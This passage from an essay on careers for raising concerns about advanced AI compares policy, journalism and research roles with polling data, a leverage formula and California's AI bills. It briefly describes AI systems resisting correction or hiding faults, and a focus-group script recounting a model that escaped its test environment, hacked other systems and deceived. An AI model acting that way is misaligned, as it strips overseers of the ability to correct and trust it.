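# Careers that give a platform for raising concerns about advanced AI, and how much influence each offers

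## What a platform is and who decides about AI

A platform is a position that gives a person's words an audience or a formal hearing they would otherwise lack. Some careers provide one for raising concerns about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A legislator's aide, a newspaper reporter, a computer science professor and an engineer at an AI company can all raise the same concern, but they will reach different audiences, and their warnings can lead to different results. A platform's value depends on whether the person's words reach a decision maker, meaning a person or body with the power to change how AI is built, used or regulated.

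The main concerns about advanced AI are loss of control, catastrophic misuse and concentration of power. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems more capable than people pursue aims their makers never intended and resist correction. Catastrophic misuse is the risk that people use AI to do harm on a huge scale, for instance by engineering a pandemic. Concentration of power is the risk that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation it now needs, and so escapes their check on its power.

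Experts disagree about how large these dangers are. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, campaigns publicly about them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed talk of human extinction. They disagree largely about whether engineers will find and fix faults as the systems improve, as they did with jet engines, or whether a capable enough system could hide a fault until nobody could fix it.

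### Audiences, formal roles and expert standing

A public audience is the most familiar kind of platform. A columnist, a podcast host or anyone else with a large following can speak to many people at once, often without an institution's permission, but the audience has no obligation to act.

By contrast, people with a formal role in a decision may be unknown to the public, such as the aide who drafts a bill, the director who votes on a company's board or the official who decides whether to open an investigation. Their employers usually restrict what they can say publicly, but they have a right to contribute to the decision, and somebody has to deal with what they say.

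Expert standing is a reputation that leads people to seek out and trust someone's judgement. It can come from research, a professional qualification or experience working where the technology is made. An expert may have no vote on decisions and no large audience, so their influence depends on people asking for their view or believing it when they offer it unasked.

People often trade one kind of platform for another. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples of people who left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher there, turned his expert standing into a public audience by founding the AI Futures Project and co-writing the widely read report *AI 2027*. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, took a formal role as chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives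 career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk. The move worked for both people in its examples, so they don't show how many others left and went unheard.

An insider tries to change an institution while working in it, and an outsider pushes for change from elsewhere. The labels are relative to a particular institution, so Leung is now an outsider to OpenAI and an insider in the British government.

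### Who holds power over AI

As of December 2026, no single body decides how AI develops. The leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, have the most direct control. They choose what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. Investors can press these leaders by offering or withholding money. Staff also have leverage because few people have the skills to replace them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide to professional campaigning, counts employees, investors and consumers as powerful stakeholders in a frontier company.

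Legislatures set the legal limits on what AI companies can do. California and New York have passed laws under which frontier companies must make their safety plans public, tell officials about catastrophic incidents and not punish whistleblowers. In the US Congress, members of both parties have backed bills that would require testing models for severe risks before release and protect AI company staff who report dangers. The president also influences whether AI development is slowed. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), leaders of frontier companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

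Regulators and public law officers apply the rules, and sometimes laws written for other purposes give them power over AI. When OpenAI set out to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated. Advocacy groups briefed their offices, and the attorneys general then imposed legal controls and safeguards on the change. This account comes partly from Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups that briefed them, so it may overstate the advocates' influence. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Courts decide what these laws mean and whether a company has broken them.

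Armed forces decide how to use AI in war, and as large customers they also affect what companies are willing to sell. At Google, for example, a letter signed by more than 3,000 employees halted the company's use of AI for military targeting in 2018, according to 80,000 Hours. But more recently Google announced that it would cooperate fully with the US government on the use of its models for "all lawful purposes".

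### From a statement to a changed decision

The Google case shows that winning a decision is not enough. Roughly five steps separate a warning from a lasting change in how people build or use AI, and each can fail on its own: attention, belief, pressure or advice, decision, and enforcement.

A warning first has to get the attention of someone who can act on it, or someone that person listens to. Most warnings fail at this step. The news moves on, and lawmakers' staff have little time. One policy expert told 80,000 Hours that almost nobody reads a fifty-page paper except the few staff who are ready to work out the details, and that a newcomer would do better to meet fifty people in Washington than to write fifty pages.

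Once a speaker has a listener's attention, the listener still has to believe the speaker. Attention can even work against belief, since a careless or exaggerated case damages the speaker's credibility and may damage that of other speakers. A single badly run meeting with a legislator's staff can make it harder for the next group to get a meeting.

Decision makers who believe a warning may still have no particular reason to act on it. Voters, donors, customers and employees can give them one by penalizing inaction. An adviser can give them one by showing them what to do and how it serves their own aims. General alarm tends to fail here because it contains no specific request. An expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted said that advocates must be "laser focused" on who they want to do what, and why those people would find it sensible.

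The decision itself can go against a bill late in the process. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, centred on transparency and became law in September 2025 after hard negotiation among the AI industry, the governor's office, Wiener and the advocacy groups that sponsored it. SB 1047 had already drawn most of the attention and belief that SB 53 needed, and SB 53 passed with a different text.

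Enforcement comes last and gets the least publicity. A law that requires a company to report dangerous incidents changes little if no official checks the reports, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when its leaders or market change. A decision can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's staff pressed the company to strengthen the language in its government contract against using its models for domestic surveillance, but experts noted that the deal left the government considerable leeway.

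If each of the five steps had an even chance of success once the step before it had succeeded, a warning would change practice about three times in a hundred. This figure is only an illustration, but it shows why it matters where in the chain a person starts. A journalist with a large audience usually starts at the attention step and needs other people for all the later ones. A trusted scientific adviser starts closer to the belief step. An official who drafts the rule is already at the decision step, though getting that job may have been the hard part.

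### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard theory of how people change institutions from within comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, the people who depend on it have two main responses. They can leave, as when customers buy elsewhere or members resign, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can complain in order to change it, which he called voice. When people exit, managers can see from the lost money or people that something is wrong, but they get little idea of what. Voice gives managers more information, but it takes more effort and they can ignore it.

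The option to leave can strengthen or weaken voice. Managers have good reason to listen to somebody who credibly threatens to leave and whose departure would hurt. But people who can leave easily may never bother to complain, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman started from the example of the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though road hauliers competed with it. Its most demanding customers, who were the most likely to fight for better service, had moved their freight to trucks, and public money covered the lost revenue.

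In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to try voice. It also makes a threat to leave more effective, because the person making it would plainly rather stay. This advantage disappears if the attachment is so strong that nobody believes the threat.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had the formal power to decide, but the employees' threat to leave overcame it. The episode is good evidence that staff at a frontier company have great power when they act together, but not that they will use it for caution, since here they used it to restore an executive whom the board had said it could not trust.

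That power depends on staff being hard to replace. 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". The theory suggests this could happen if AI systems come to do most AI research, because human researchers would then put less pressure on the company by threatening to quit.

Hirschman also saw that some exits are never complete. A customer can leave a toothpaste brand behind, but a citizen who leaves a political party still lives under the government it forms, and an engineer who resigns from an AI company still lives in the world its products affect. Such people have a reason to stay and resist, for fear that things will get worse without them, or to leave and keep arguing from outside. Hirschman distrusted the first motive. He saw from American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts how easily the hope of future influence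 becomes an excuse for never using it.

A later article, *Taking Voice Seriously*, revises the theory. It argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave at all and so have to organise, but that they respond less when only some members can leave. The article is about public goods, so applying it to AI is only an analogy, but a suggestive one. A researcher with three job offers is close to the first case, and the public, which cannot opt out of what AI does to the world, is close to the second. An employee who would have to give up a great deal of money to leave falls in between.

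### From small research circles to mass attention

For its first two decades, concern about advanced AI was confined to a few small groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider readership in 2014. Many people in these groups distrusted publicity. Newspapers tended to illustrate the subject with killer robots from films, which made the researchers less credible to computer scientists. They also feared that publicizing how powerful AI would be might tempt others to race to build it. This fear had some basis, because several founders of OpenAI had voiced the same safety concerns before they started it in 2015.

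The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to wide public attention. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Over the next few years, campaigning became a profession. In 2025 an alliance of child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups helped to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. By autumn 2026, after a series of public resignations from AI companies, Ortutay and Sanders were describing loss of control of AI as a worry no longer confined to science fiction. Data centres had also become an issue in major midterm races.

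American opinion followed a somewhat different curve. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. Most of the rise came in 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the public warnings began, and the figures cannot separate the effects of the two. The share was again 52 percent in 2026, after three more years of advocacy.

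Answers to other questions have changed, and opinion is negative overall. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents, and in all five more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Results do depend on the wording. 80,000 Hours cites a poll by the magazine *The Argument* in which 39 percent viewed AI's effect on society positively and 33 percent negatively. According to Gallup, young adults in particular have become more sceptical in 2026, after two years in which attitudes had been improving.

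The public also takes the extreme risks seriously when pollsters ask about them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Americans were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. But telling a pollster that something is concerning takes no effort, so these answers don't show how many people would change their vote over it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

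AI may come to divide the parties. 80,000 Hours describes opinion on AI as free of clear partisan lines "for now", but that description is getting harder to maintain. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held that view. The parties are closer on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that majorities of Democrats, independents and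 Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate AI.

This concern doesn't clearly belong to either party. In Labow's figures, 39 percent of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, more than favor either one. The concern is also far from universal. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. A speaker whose audience in Ohio is already worried may have to explain elsewhere why AI is a concern at all.

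## How to estimate the leverage of a position

Leverage is the expected change in important decisions that one person causes by holding a position, per year of work. Nobody can measure it directly, but someone choosing between careers can split it into parts and make a rough guess at each:

leverage = (odds × reach × difference × value) − harm

- Odds are the chance of getting the post and keeping it.
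- Reach is the number of decisions a year that the person's words get to.
- Difference is how much likelier each decision is to go well with this person in the post than with whoever would otherwise hold it.
- Value is how much a better decision matters.
- Harm is the damage the person can expect to do, in the same units as the benefit.

Because odds, reach, difference and value multiply, a high figure for one can't make up for a zero in another. A columnist with a million readers has no leverage if no decision maker acts differently because of the column.

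### Credibility, access, freedom and timing

The difference is the hardest part to guess, so it helps to break it down. Suppose a legislator's aide is worried about AI risk. The aide needs a chance to raise the concern with the legislator (access), and the rules of the job have to permit it (freedom to speak). The legislator then has to believe the aide (credibility), and the decision has to be open enough that one more argument could change it (timing). If the chances of these are 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2, the aide changes about 2 decisions in every 100.

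Much of that effect comes with the job, because another aide at the same desk would have the same access, rules and legislative calendar. If that aide cared less about AI and raised it half as often, they would tip about 1 decision in 100. The difference between the two aides is then about 1 decision in 100, half of what the first aide seems to achieve.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if someone else, or no one, had held the position, and it varies a lot between employers. At a group that campaigns on AI risk, every serious applicant shares the group's aim, so the hire makes a difference only by being more skilled than the runner-up. In a newsroom or a legislator's office, the runner-up might never bring up AI. 80,000 Hours has heard that AI advocacy groups struggle to find strong candidates as they grow. Some posts would otherwise stay empty, and then the hire's whole effect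 counts. If the runner-up would have done better, the hire's net effect is negative.

Jobs with more access often allow less freedom, because employers restrict what insiders say publicly, and the choice between staying and leaving depends partly on this tradeoff. Timing is the factor that varies most from year to year. A timing figure of 0.2 could describe four years in which nothing can pass, followed by one with a policy window (a short period, often after an event, when a blocked law or rule can get through). Someone who leaves in the fourth year misses nearly all of the job's value, so the odds include keeping the post as well as getting it.

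### Three careers compared

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements. Every decision has the same value, 1, and harm is zero.

| Position | Odds | Decisions reached per year | Difference | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative aide | 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Reporter | 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Company researcher | 0.02 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Company researcher, better odds | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

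On these numbers, the aide has three times the leverage of the researcher and six times that of the reporter. The reporter reaches the most decisions but has little effect on each. The researcher has the greatest effect on each decision but will probably never get the job. Raising the researcher's chance of being hired from 0.02 to 0.1 puts the researcher ahead of the aide. The two have equal leverage at 0.06, so an applicant should prefer the company to the legislature only if they think the company is more likely than that to hire them.

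The main problem with general rankings of careers is that they have to assume a typical applicant, and real applicants' odds can easily differ by a factor of five. A machine learning PhD and a former campaign manager could use the same formula, agree about every feature of the jobs and still correctly reach opposite conclusions. Personal fit should be part of the estimate from the start because it changes both an applicant's odds and the difference they would make, since someone who is good at the work is more likely to persuade people. 80,000 Hours recommends advocacy to people who are a good fit for it, and warns that those who would hate tailoring a message to an audience that doesn't share their views probably wouldn't enjoy it.

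The order also changes for someone who already has offers. With the odds of getting each job set to 1, the researcher's leverage is 0.1 a year, the aide's 0.03 and the reporter's 0.01. Applying for a job with low odds is also a better choice than the table suggests if the applicant has a fallback. Someone who tries for the company first, at odds of 0.02, and then for the legislature has a combined leverage of about 0.008, which is higher than for either alone, as long as the first attempt doesn't take much time.

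These figures are all rough. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, more than enough to erase the aide's lead. The estimate is more useful for finding out which guess the decision depends on. Here it's the chance of being hired, which a person can learn a lot about in a few weeks by applying. The difference is much harder to learn about, although polls and experiments offer some evidence on one part of it, credibility.

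### Whom the public trusts

Each year the polling company Gallup asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of various professions. In the ratings published in January 2026, a majority gave high marks only to nurses, military veterans, doctors and pharmacists. *Nurses still top ethics rankings* (2026), a news report on the survey, says 67 percent gave high marks to veterans and 7 percent to members of Congress. More people gave journalists, lawyers and business executives low marks than high ones.

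In the survey a year earlier, 59 percent of adults rated military officers highly, while 68 percent gave lobbyists low marks (The Washington Times, 2025). In Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low*, television reporters, lobbyists and members of Congress were the only professions that most Americans rated low.

Some of these averages hide differences between the parties. Health Populi's *While nurses continue to rank top in honesty and ethics* (2026) reports that Democrats rate journalists 33 points higher than Republicans do, while Republicans rate veterans 19 points higher than Democrats do. Gallup found no significant party difference on lawyers, business executives or members of Congress. The same warning may therefore be more credible to Republicans if it comes from a retired officer, and to Democrats if it comes from a newspaper reporter.

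British survey respondents trust academics much more than journalists. In a telephone survey of 1,022 adults for Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 82 percent trusted professors to tell the truth. Scientists ranked just below professors, and engineers ranked above both, at 90 percent. Business leaders and journalists were near the bottom, with politicians and social media influencers last. An engineer at an AI company might start with more public trust than the company's chief executive, though the question wasn't about AI.

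People also trust university researchers on AI specifically. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, whose most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, and the share was higher among conservatives (29 percent) and people who had never used AI (35 percent). Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports from the same survey that 69 percent named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most, and that far fewer named AI companies and their leaders. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it had an interest in that result.

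Respondents heard about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, and mostly not from the people they trusted. A professor who wants to reach the public therefore usually needs a reporter or a popular channel. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted academic researchers.

Public trust matters only when the public influences the decision. Members of Congress, for example, are among the least trusted people in America, but they still write its laws.

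### Whether the messenger changes minds

Experiments so far have found little evidence that attributing a message to a trusted source makes it more persuasive. In a preregistered test, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Four groups read a short text that presented AI as either good or bad for the environment and was attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's belief that AI helps the environment by about 28 points when attributed to the scientist and 30 when attributed to the journalist. The positive text raised that belief by 20 or 21 points, depending on the source.

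The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and chance alone could easily produce one such result among so many. The content had wider effects. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points and lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 10.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people arguments about public policies, telling one group that the arguments came from a policy expert, another that they came from an expert AI model, and a third nothing about the source. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* that the arguments moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points on average, and that the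 labels made no difference, even though most participants believed them.

Neither experiment was about catastrophic risk, where claims are harder to check and a speaker's standing might matter more. The evidence on catastrophic risk is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed by a conversation with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

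People new to the argument changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. There was no control group, the figures leave out about half of the audience, and people who come to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical. One of the two authors was also the speaker. The result suggests that an hour with a committed advocate can somewhat change an interested newcomer's view, but it can't show whether another speaker would have done better or worse.

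Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing messengers on this topic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script on AI risk. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The new script had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering.

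Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, gives no sample size and changed other lines between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The finding still fits the randomised experiments, in which what people heard mattered more than who said it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test by people who work in advocacy and communications, found that extinction was the least effective theme and jobs and children the most effective.

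These results suggest caution about rating a position as much more influential just because the public respects the profession. But the readers in these experiments were already paying attention. Outside the laboratory, a professor's title may secure a place at a hearing that a stranger with the same argument would never get, and experiments of this kind can't measure that advantage. Professional standing may therefore help people reach an audience more than it helps them persuade one.

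### How few people do advocacy

If hardly anyone is raising a concern with decision makers, one more person is less likely to duplicate what others would have done. Several estimates suggest that this is true of advocacy on AI risk, but most come from people with a stake in the answer.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the whole field of AI safety governance at roughly 45 organisations and 500 people, with only about a fifth of them doing advocacy. By comparison, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organisations as observers by 2025. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The essay also gives a ratio for the United States of about 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate, based on a count of public staff listings. The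 count was made by the head of another advocacy group, a group that most of the field's large funders had declined to fund, and it leaves out government employees and most professors.

The author also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, but this is a guess based on one person's meetings, mainly in Europe and at international bodies. A figure that is easier to check comes from a UN consultation on AI, where fewer than 1 in 100 of the 1,534 written submissions explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence. A reader pointed out that about 7 percent raised the broader concern of losing control of AI in some form.

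In a survey at a February 2026 summit on existential risk, attendees chose up to three subfields that it was most important to give significantly more resources. Advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance work, while only 15 percent chose technical safety research. 80,000 Hours says that the AI safety leaders surveyed identified advocacy as the most under-resourced subfield relative to its importance, which is slightly different from the question they answered. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. All had been invited to a meeting about these risks, and some work in the subfields they were judging. 80,000 Hours also has an interest, since it encourages people to take up advocacy careers.

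Rethink Priorities, a research group looking for new projects to support, commissioned a review from Michael Dickens, who looked at 77 organisations and concluded that communication, and policy advocacy aimed at getting measures implemented, are neglected. *Messages, frames and messengers* is by a communications specialist new to the field, who looked for anyone training doctors, clergy and other trusted nonexperts to talk to sceptical adults about AI, and found nobody. The specialist was pitching an organisation to do this, mainly for others to build, and asked readers to point out any that already existed.

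The agreement among these estimates is some evidence for them, but the people making them know each other and partly rely on the same counts. The estimates best support the claim that few people do this work full time. They don't show that one more person would change much. A small field can even lower a newcomer's leverage because it has few jobs, and 80,000 Hours warns that people without relevant experience may find it hard to get one.

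According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, persuaded a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a statement on the risk and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. If nobody else would have done this, nearly all of the effect is due to him. But a hearing is only a step towards a decision, and the account comes from someone who wants more people to do the same.

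### Where estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake is to treat audience size as influence, because views, subscribers and citations can be counted exactly and changed decisions rarely can. In the worked example, doubling the reporter's readership adds nothing unless it also raises the number of decisions reached or the difference made to each. Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *Messages, frames and messengers* cites a 2014 study by Gilens and Page, which found that economic elites dominate American policy, and a review by Burstein, which found that opinion does affect policy, especially on issues the public cares about. Field experiments on news coverage are a better guide to a reporter's influence than circulation.

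Repeated exposure makes influence even harder to attribute. The same essay on political will cites research by Broockman and Kalla on long, personal doorstep conversations, which are among the most effective known forms of persuasion. A ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is barely noticeable. The essay concludes that officials need to hear a concern many times from independent people before they act. If that's right, the tenth advocate to visit an office may matter as much as the first, but neither can claim to have changed the official's mind.

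80,000 Hours notes that several groups often work on the same bill and each claims part of the result. Dividing the credit equally doesn't show how much difference each group made, because that depends on how much other support the bill had. If a bill passes by one vote, every supporter's vote was decisive, but if it passes by twenty, no single vote was. Someone choosing a career can't know the margin beforehand, so they need to estimate the chance that their contribution will change the result. That chance may be close to zero for a popular bill backed by a dozen organisations, even if the bill is very important.

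Ignoring who would otherwise get the job inflates the estimate most for prestigious posts. A famous newspaper or a leading AI company has hundreds of qualified applicants, and the runner-up is usually almost as good at the job. A new hire can still differ from the runner-up in how they use their discretion, such as which stories they pitch, which risks they test for, or which clause they fight to keep in a draft. For a person who expects to do the job exactly as the employer wants, a reasonable estimate of the difference is near zero. A complete estimate would also include the work the runner-up does elsewhere, perhaps on the same problem.

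People leave out harm more often than any other part of the estimate, perhaps because it's unpleasant to think about. Suppose the aide in the worked example, once hired, has a 2 percent chance each year of a blunder that prevents one good decision, such as alienating the committee member whose vote a bill needs. Multiplying that chance by the odds of 0.2 gives an expected harm of 0.004, which cuts the aide's leverage from 0.006 to 0.002.

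Competent people can also do harm. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that acting on AI too early could lock in bad rules, and Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, argues that raising awareness without concrete proposals can speed up the race it was meant to slow. The weight these objections deserve depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without intervention. But an overly cautious advocate, who plays down the danger to avoid offending anyone, may keep getting meetings without changing anything.

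## Policy: government staff, elected office, think tanks and advocacy groups

The legislative aide did well in the worked comparison because aides work close to decisions from the start. Other policy jobs involve different tradeoffs between access and freedom to speak. Elected members can say almost anything, but they have to win an election first. An official who writes a rule may be unable to discuss it in public.

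### Five jobs in policy

Aides in the US Congress write briefings, prepare questions for hearings, negotiate the text of bills and recommend how the member should vote. One aide often handles technology alongside health, trade and other subjects, so an aide who knows AI well can shape most of what the office does about it. Committee staff usually have more influence over a bill, because they write the version that the committee votes on. Most aides start as interns, campaign workers or junior staff who answer constituents' letters. Aides speak in the member's name, and one who published a dissenting view on AI risk could expect to lose the job, since members can dismiss staff at will.

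Agency officials decide what a law or an order means in practice. At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, staff help decide which dangers to test for. The department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Specialists can apply for ordinary jobs, take temporary expert appointments, or come on loan from universities and nonprofits. They can't reveal classified material or companies' secrets, and they usually need permission to publish about their work.

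Elected legislators are the only people on this list who can introduce a bill and vote on it. They are also the freest to speak, since the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. Voters and donors restrain them more than rules do. Almost everyone has a very low chance of winning a seat in Congress. State legislatures are easier to enter, and they have passed the binding American laws on frontier AI. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember with a computer science degree, sponsored his state's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025.

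Think tank analysts write the studies and model clauses that aides and officials borrow. Most arrive with a graduate degree or government experience, and many leave for jobs with more direct power. For example, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law by Ziosi and colleagues, had thirteen authors. One has since joined the California agency that receives companies' incident reports, one has joined Anthropic, and two have joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Dean Ball, an outside adviser on the report, now works at OpenAI. Most American think tanks are charities, so tax law forbids them to support candidates and limits how much they can lobby. Otherwise, their analysts can publish whatever their directors and donors will tolerate.

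Advocates ask decision makers for something specific. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means proposing the idea, helping to draft the text and organising support. Formal credentials matter less in advocacy than elsewhere in policy. For example, Encode, one of the groups behind California's AI bills, began as a high school student's campaign. The law places few limits on what advocates can say, but they depend on lawmakers agreeing to meet them again, so many avoid criticising the people they lobby. A group that wants to avoid the limits on lobbying by charities can organise as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

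### What civil servants may say

The Hatch Act of 1939, the main American law on political activity by civil servants, bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election, raising money for candidates or running for partisan office. They also can't engage in political activity on duty or in a government building. Most can campaign in their free time, but career senior executives and staff at agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency can't take an active part in partisan campaigns even then. Congressional aides fall under separate ethics rules.

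The act covers less than many officials assume. It defines political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan candidate or a partisan group. An official can, without breaking the act, say at a weekend conference that advanced AI could escape human control. Urging the audience to vote for a candidate who agrees would break it if the official were speaking in an official capacity.

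Other rules restrict more of what an official would want to say about AI. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect statements public employees make as part of their official duties. An official who writes a memo warning about AI can therefore face discipline for it, unless another law protects the disclosure. Employees have more protection when they speak as private citizens on matters of public concern, but courts weigh that speech against the employer's interest in running its office. Ethics rules also restrict outside pay for speaking or writing about official work.

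British rules restrict officials' private political activity more than American rules do. Senior civil servants and those in the grades just below them may not take part in national political activity, which under the Civil Service Management Code includes speaking publicly or writing to newspapers on matters of national political controversy. Once AI regulation divides the parties, a British official at that level who publishes a personal article about it risks breaking the code, while an American counterpart could often publish the same article with a disclaimer. But British officials usually keep their posts when the government changes, so they can wait years for a chance to influence policy.

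### Fellowships and their critics

Fellowships are the usual way for a scientist or engineer to enter government in mid-career. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and now places them in agencies too. TechCongress places technologists in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, specializes in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. A fellowship typically lasts a year or two, and an outside organization often pays the salary, so the office gets a specialist at no cost. Many fellows then stay in government.

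In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that worked on AI. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics in the article argued that this network was drawing policymakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the licensing rules some people in the network favored would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's leaders was married to Anthropic's president.

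Horizon replied that host offices choose their own fellows, that the fellows work for those offices, and that its funders don't direct the fellows' advice. Defenders add that Congress has few technical staff and would depend more on company lobbyists without fellows. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress, through the science association's programme.

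The reply works better against the charge of direct control than against the charge of selection. A donor who pays for AI specialists but not for, say, labor economists changes the expertise available to an office, even if nobody gives the fellows instructions. Public funding for technical staff would largely remove this problem. Selection also reduces the difference an applicant makes by taking a fellowship, because the runner-up probably shares the concern about AI risk. The program can still make a large difference if the office would otherwise have had no specialist.

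### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's two bills show what each of these jobs can contribute. Three advocacy groups sponsored Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, keep the means to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules, and a new state office would have overseen the law.

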